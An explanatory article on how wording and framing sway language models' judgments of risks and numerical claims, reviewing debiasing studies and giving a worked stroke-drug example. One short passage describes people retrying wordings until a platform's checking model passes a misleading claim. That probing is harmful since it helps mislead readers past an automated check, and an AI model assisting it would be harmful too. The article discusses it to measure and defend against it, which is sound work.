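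Expertise doesn't reliably help. McShane and Gal had earlier given their questions about p-values to researchers in medicine, economics, psychology and other fields, who were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05. Statisticians made the same mistake somewhat less often. McShane and colleagues also describe a 2002 study by Haller and Krauss, who showed psychologists six false statements about what a p-value means. Only 6 of the 30 instructors who taught statistics recognized that all six were false, and none of the 44 students did.

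Models can also do better than people when the task is a calculation and the prompt supplies the data. GPT-4 corrected for false positives in more than 90% of its answers about a screening test, and newer models compared pay raises under inflation more accurately than people did. Given the risks in the snack example, a model can easily calculate that the increase affects one more person in 1,000. That answer is easy to check, unlike a severity score of 3.8.

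This advantage is limited in practice. A press release that gives a figure of "25%" often omits the starting risk, which someone has to find before doing the calculation. Models can also misjudge a claim when only the form of its numbers changes. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found weaknesses when researchers altered the numerical expressions in claims, and recommends using a model's output to support a human decision rather than as an authoritative verdict.

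People who want to mislead could exploit these weaknesses. If a platform checks every post with the same model, a writer can try different wordings until one passes, then reuse it. This is harder with a team of human editors, who may notice repeated versions of the same claim.

However, a model's errors are easier to measure than an editor's. A website can run a matched-prompt test to measure how much wording changes its model's ratings before it uses them to flag anything.

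## Which safeguards make a model's judgment depend less on wording?

Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure in a prompt works better than telling the model not to be swayed by wording. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up to their advice study, the recommendation changed with the wording 34.2% of the time. Rewriting the prompt to state both chances reduced this to 6.7%, while the instruction reduced it only to 22.8%.

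### Telling the model to be careful

A general warning about cognitive biases reduces them only slightly. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases, with and without a request to keep cognitive biases in mind. With the warning, the model wrote answers that were 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and no bias disappeared. A model's discussion of bias is therefore poor evidence that it has avoided bias. The 6.9% figure combines all the biases, so it doesn't measure the warning's effect on framing alone.

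Zhang and colleagues used a more specific instruction. They told the model to identify both probabilities before giving advice, and to base its recommendation on them and on the facts of the case. This reduced changes in advice by a third and cut the average increase in rated risk under loss wording from 0.36 points to 0.15.

The answer format may have made the instruction less effective. The model had to give its recommendation first and its explanation last, so a conversational model could not write down the two probabilities before making its recommendation. Asking for the probabilities at the top of the answer would be easy to test.

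Telling a model to be objective can also make its choices depend more on framing. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small models dilemmas about ethics, emergency medicine, court cases and personal obligations. They tried to keep the facts the same while changing which values the story emphasized, how soon the consequences seemed, or how vividly the text described them. These changes altered 28.6% of choices in Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% in Mistral 7B and 32.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the researchers told the models to evaluate the options objectively, the figures rose to between 50% and 54%.

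With two options, choosing at random would change the answer half the time. The instruction may have made these small models' answers almost random, rather than more sensitive to the frames. The frames also didn't restate any probabilities, so the result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding. But it is a good reason to test an instruction on the model that will receive it.

### Changing what the model reads

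Zhang and colleagues call their rewrite probability canonicalization. It uses the same new sentence for a prompt that mentions a 60% chance of a positive outcome and for one that mentions a 40% chance of not getting it. The new sentence gives the 60% chance first, then the 40% chance.

The gain and loss prompts are then word-for-word identical, so the 6.7% of answers that still differed must be run-to-run variation. This explains why the figure is so close to the 7.1% for repeated prompts. The rewrite removes the difference in wording before it can affect the answer, so it should work on any model, but it doesn't make the model itself resistant to framing.

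But the new sentence also frames the choice, because it always gives the good outcome first. If a model gives more weight to the first number, everyone might get the advice that gain wording used to produce. Putting the bad outcome first in half the runs would show whether this happens.

Identical prompts make the advice more consistent but not necessarily better. Most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure whether any remedy made the advice more accurate.

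An experiment on race and gender suggests why instructing a model does less than rewriting its prompt. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. It compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log odds, where a distance of 1 means the odds of "yes" differ by a factor of about 2.7.

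| What the model received | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would decide without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Cleaned text later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without the information. A cleaned version of the text didn't help while the original was still in the conversation. In a new conversation with only the cleaned text, the model never receives the information, so the difference from those answers is zero by construction.

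A model told to ignore information has to estimate how much that information changed its answer and then correct by that amount. The corrections in this experiment were far off, and a rewrite avoids the need for them.

A frame is harder to remove from a prompt than a person's race, because the prompt has to express the probability somehow. The closest equivalent is to state both the chance that an outcome happens and the chance that it doesn't. Christian and Mazor let the models send cleaned prompts to a fresh copy of themselves, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it wrote after being told to ignore race and gender. A fixed template, or a program that checks that the two probabilities add up to 100%, is safer than trusting the model to rewrite its own prompt.

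### Asking for a calculation or several estimates

When a question has a numerical answer, asking the model for the arithmetic can remove the framing effect. Jhang tested this in November 2026 with problems about two groups. Suppose 60% of patients belong to a group with a 55% success rate, and the other 40% to a group with a 25% success rate. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 25% = 43%. The negative version gives failure rates of 45% and 75% but still asks for the overall *success* rate, so the right answer is the same.

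Jhang also asked for several estimates at once, with or without a weight for each, and averaged them. The idea comes from research on people, whose errors sometimes cancel out when they guess more than once. The table gives average results for four models, in percentage points.

| What the prompt requested | Difference between wordings | Error on framing problems | Error on base-rate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
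| One direct answer | 9.22 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Arithmetic steps, then an answer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.04 | 2.13 | 10.51 |

Using several unweighted estimates almost eliminated the framing effect and made answers to the framing problems nearly perfect, but it increased the error on base-rate problems by about half. Someone who tested this remedy only on framing would have adopted it without noticing the added error.

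The calculation also has to suit the problem. In an earlier round, Jhang gave models a template with lines for a starting belief, the effect of the evidence and a final estimate, and required answers on unusual scales such as 0 to 13. This template reduced the difference between wordings on the framing problems from 22 points to 11 in Nemotron 3.5, but raised it from 13 to 33 in the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The template may have led GPT-4o-mini to update a belief when those problems required a weighted average.

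None of these calculations determines whether a drug that spares six people in 1,000 deserves a 2 or a 3 on a benefit scale.

### Hiding words and reversing the question

An older remedy is to replace suggestive words with meaningless codes. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, tested it on a version of the Linda problem. The model read about a woman with a colorful coat reading in a café, and had to say whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. Four models gave no correct answers in 80 runs with the original wording. With the codes, they gave 13 correct answers in 40 runs if the prompt explained roughly what each code stood for, and 14 in 40 if it didn't.

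Those similar totals combine opposite results. GPT-4 was right in all ten runs with explanations and in one of ten without them, while Gemini was right in none with explanations and in all ten without. Llama 2 was never right. When Chadimová and colleagues asked models to count combinations in a table, Llama 3.1 found 230 of the 235 correct combinations with codes, up from 194, but it also wrongly reported more combinations that were too infrequent to qualify.

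For a health claim, masking could hide a drug's name or an alarming adjective. It can't hide the figure, because the evaluator needs it.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) instead have the model answer a question, rewrite the question in the opposite frame, write a guideline for treating both versions alike, and then revise its answer. They tested this on social stereotypes, such as the paired claims that men are more rational and that women are more emotional. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by an average of 92% on one benchmark.

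The right answer to all of those questions was "unknown", because the text didn't give enough information to pick a person. A model that just became more cautious would therefore also do well, and the result can't show whether accuracy suffers when the text does support a definite answer. Reversing the question may also contribute less than it seems to. In Llama 3.1 8B, only asking for a revision cut the difference on disability questions from 12.3 points to 2.1, and the full method cut it to 0.2. Nobody appears to have tried DeFrame on numerical risks.

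### Intervening inside the model

Someone who runs a downloadable model can also change its internal calculations. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can compare these lists for prompts that encourage a bias and prompts that discourage it, and take the average difference as a direction v. They then subtract some of it while the model works:

new state = old state − α × v

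where α sets the strength of the change. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used this method, called activation steering, on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. One of their four groups of biases covered base rates and three other errors of judgment, but not gain and loss framing. Steering reduced the share of biased answers in that group by 28% on average.

Steering lowered Llama's scores on 25 tests of general ability by less than one point on average, but it lowered Qwen's by 19 points when it targeted errors of judgment. Steering in random directions also reduced bias, and the directions that Huang and colleagues found did only 1.6% better. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, rather than from removing a specific bias.

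Debiasing prompts made models much less likely to favor the first option in a list. On the judgment problems, though, such prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4%. Accuracy here means how often a model gave the same answer as it did without the biasing detail.

Hwang and colleagues had more success against framing by combining steering with a prompt that told the model to step back and rely on its core values. The share of choices that changed fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. Many of their dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so more stable choices aren't necessarily better ones. Website developers who use a commercial model over the internet can't apply either method, because they have no access to the model's internal state.

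### Checking a claim about a stroke drug

This leaves most evaluators with remedies that change the prompt. Suppose a press release claims that a drug "cuts strokes by 30%, with serious bleeding in only 1 in 200 patients". The release gives no starting risk for the 30% relative reduction and no comparison group for the 1 in 200 absolute risk. The evaluator can check the claim in five steps.

1. Find both baselines. The trial report shows that over five years, 20 in 1,000 people without the drug had a stroke and 2 in 1,000 had a serious bleed.
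2. Convert everything to counts out of 1,000. A 30% reduction from 20 leaves 14 strokes, and 1 in 200 is 5 in 1,000. The drug therefore prevents 6 strokes and causes 3 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it.
3. State both complements, as in the table below.
4. Ask the model for its judgment in two versions, one that lists the bad outcomes first and one that lists the good outcomes first. Run each version many times in new conversations.
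5. Compare the difference between the versions with the variation among runs of the same version.

| Out of 1,000 people over five years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Have a stroke | 20 | 14 |
| Have no stroke | 980 | 986 |
| Have a serious bleed | 2 | 5 |
| Have no serious bleed | 998 | 995 |

The need for a baseline follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment on models. Zhou and Zhang found that headlines influenced the model less when it also received the article, which gives some indirect support for including a baseline.

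Most of the evidence for using counts comes from studies of people. Araya describes research in which sixth graders given counts did as well on Bayesian problems as adults given probabilities. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that counts still leave some calculation to the reader, so the evaluator should do the subtraction too, preferably with ordinary software. For models, Jhang's results support doing the arithmetic before asking for an answer, but it is only an inference that this will stop a model from overrating a relative risk reduction.

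Stating both complements has the most direct support, from Zhang and colleagues' advice scenarios. Their study also used the comparison with repeated runs. The recommendation to reverse the order of the outcomes is inferred from the weakness in their rewrite. Nobody appears to have tested all five steps together.

To see how the last step works, suppose the model rates the drug's overall benefit from 1 to 5, with 20 runs of each version. It gives an average of 2.9 when the good outcomes come first and 2.4 when the bad ones do, and ratings within each version have a standard deviation of 0.6. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about

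1.96 × 0.6 × √(2 / 20) = 0.37

The difference of 0.5 is larger than that margin, so the order still affects the rating. The evaluator should then publish the counts and leave the rating to a person. With only five runs of each version, the margin would be about 0.74, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

A difference smaller than the margin doesn't prove that the order has no effect. If the averages differed by 0.1, the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.27 to 0.47. That range is narrow enough if the evaluator decided beforehand that half a point wouldn't matter, but not if a quarter of a point could move the claim across a threshold.

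Whether preventing six strokes is worth causing three serious bleeds depends on how badly each would affect the patient, so getting a rating of 2.9 under both orders isn't enough to decide it.

Forty runs per claim would be expensive for a site that checks thousands of posts. The site could do the first three steps for every claim and use repeated runs only for ratings close to a threshold.

### When nobody can find the baseline

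If neither the press release nor the trial report gives the stroke rate without the drug, the evaluator shouldn't ask the model how large the benefit is, because nobody can judge that from the available information.

The evaluator can still check whether the trial found a 30% reduction and can specify the missing figure, which is the share of similar people who have a stroke within five years without the drug. If other research gives a plausible range for that figure, the evaluator can calculate the benefit at both ends of the range and label the result as an estimate. A number from the model's memory isn't a safe substitute, as GPT-4's overestimate in the pneumonia case showed.

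The verdict should also have its own label, such as "missing baseline". With a general "uncertain", a reader couldn't tell whether the baseline is missing or the evidence is complete but the decision is close, and each case calls for a different response. Zhang and colleagues' instruction told models to state any missing information, but the study didn't measure separately whether that line worked.
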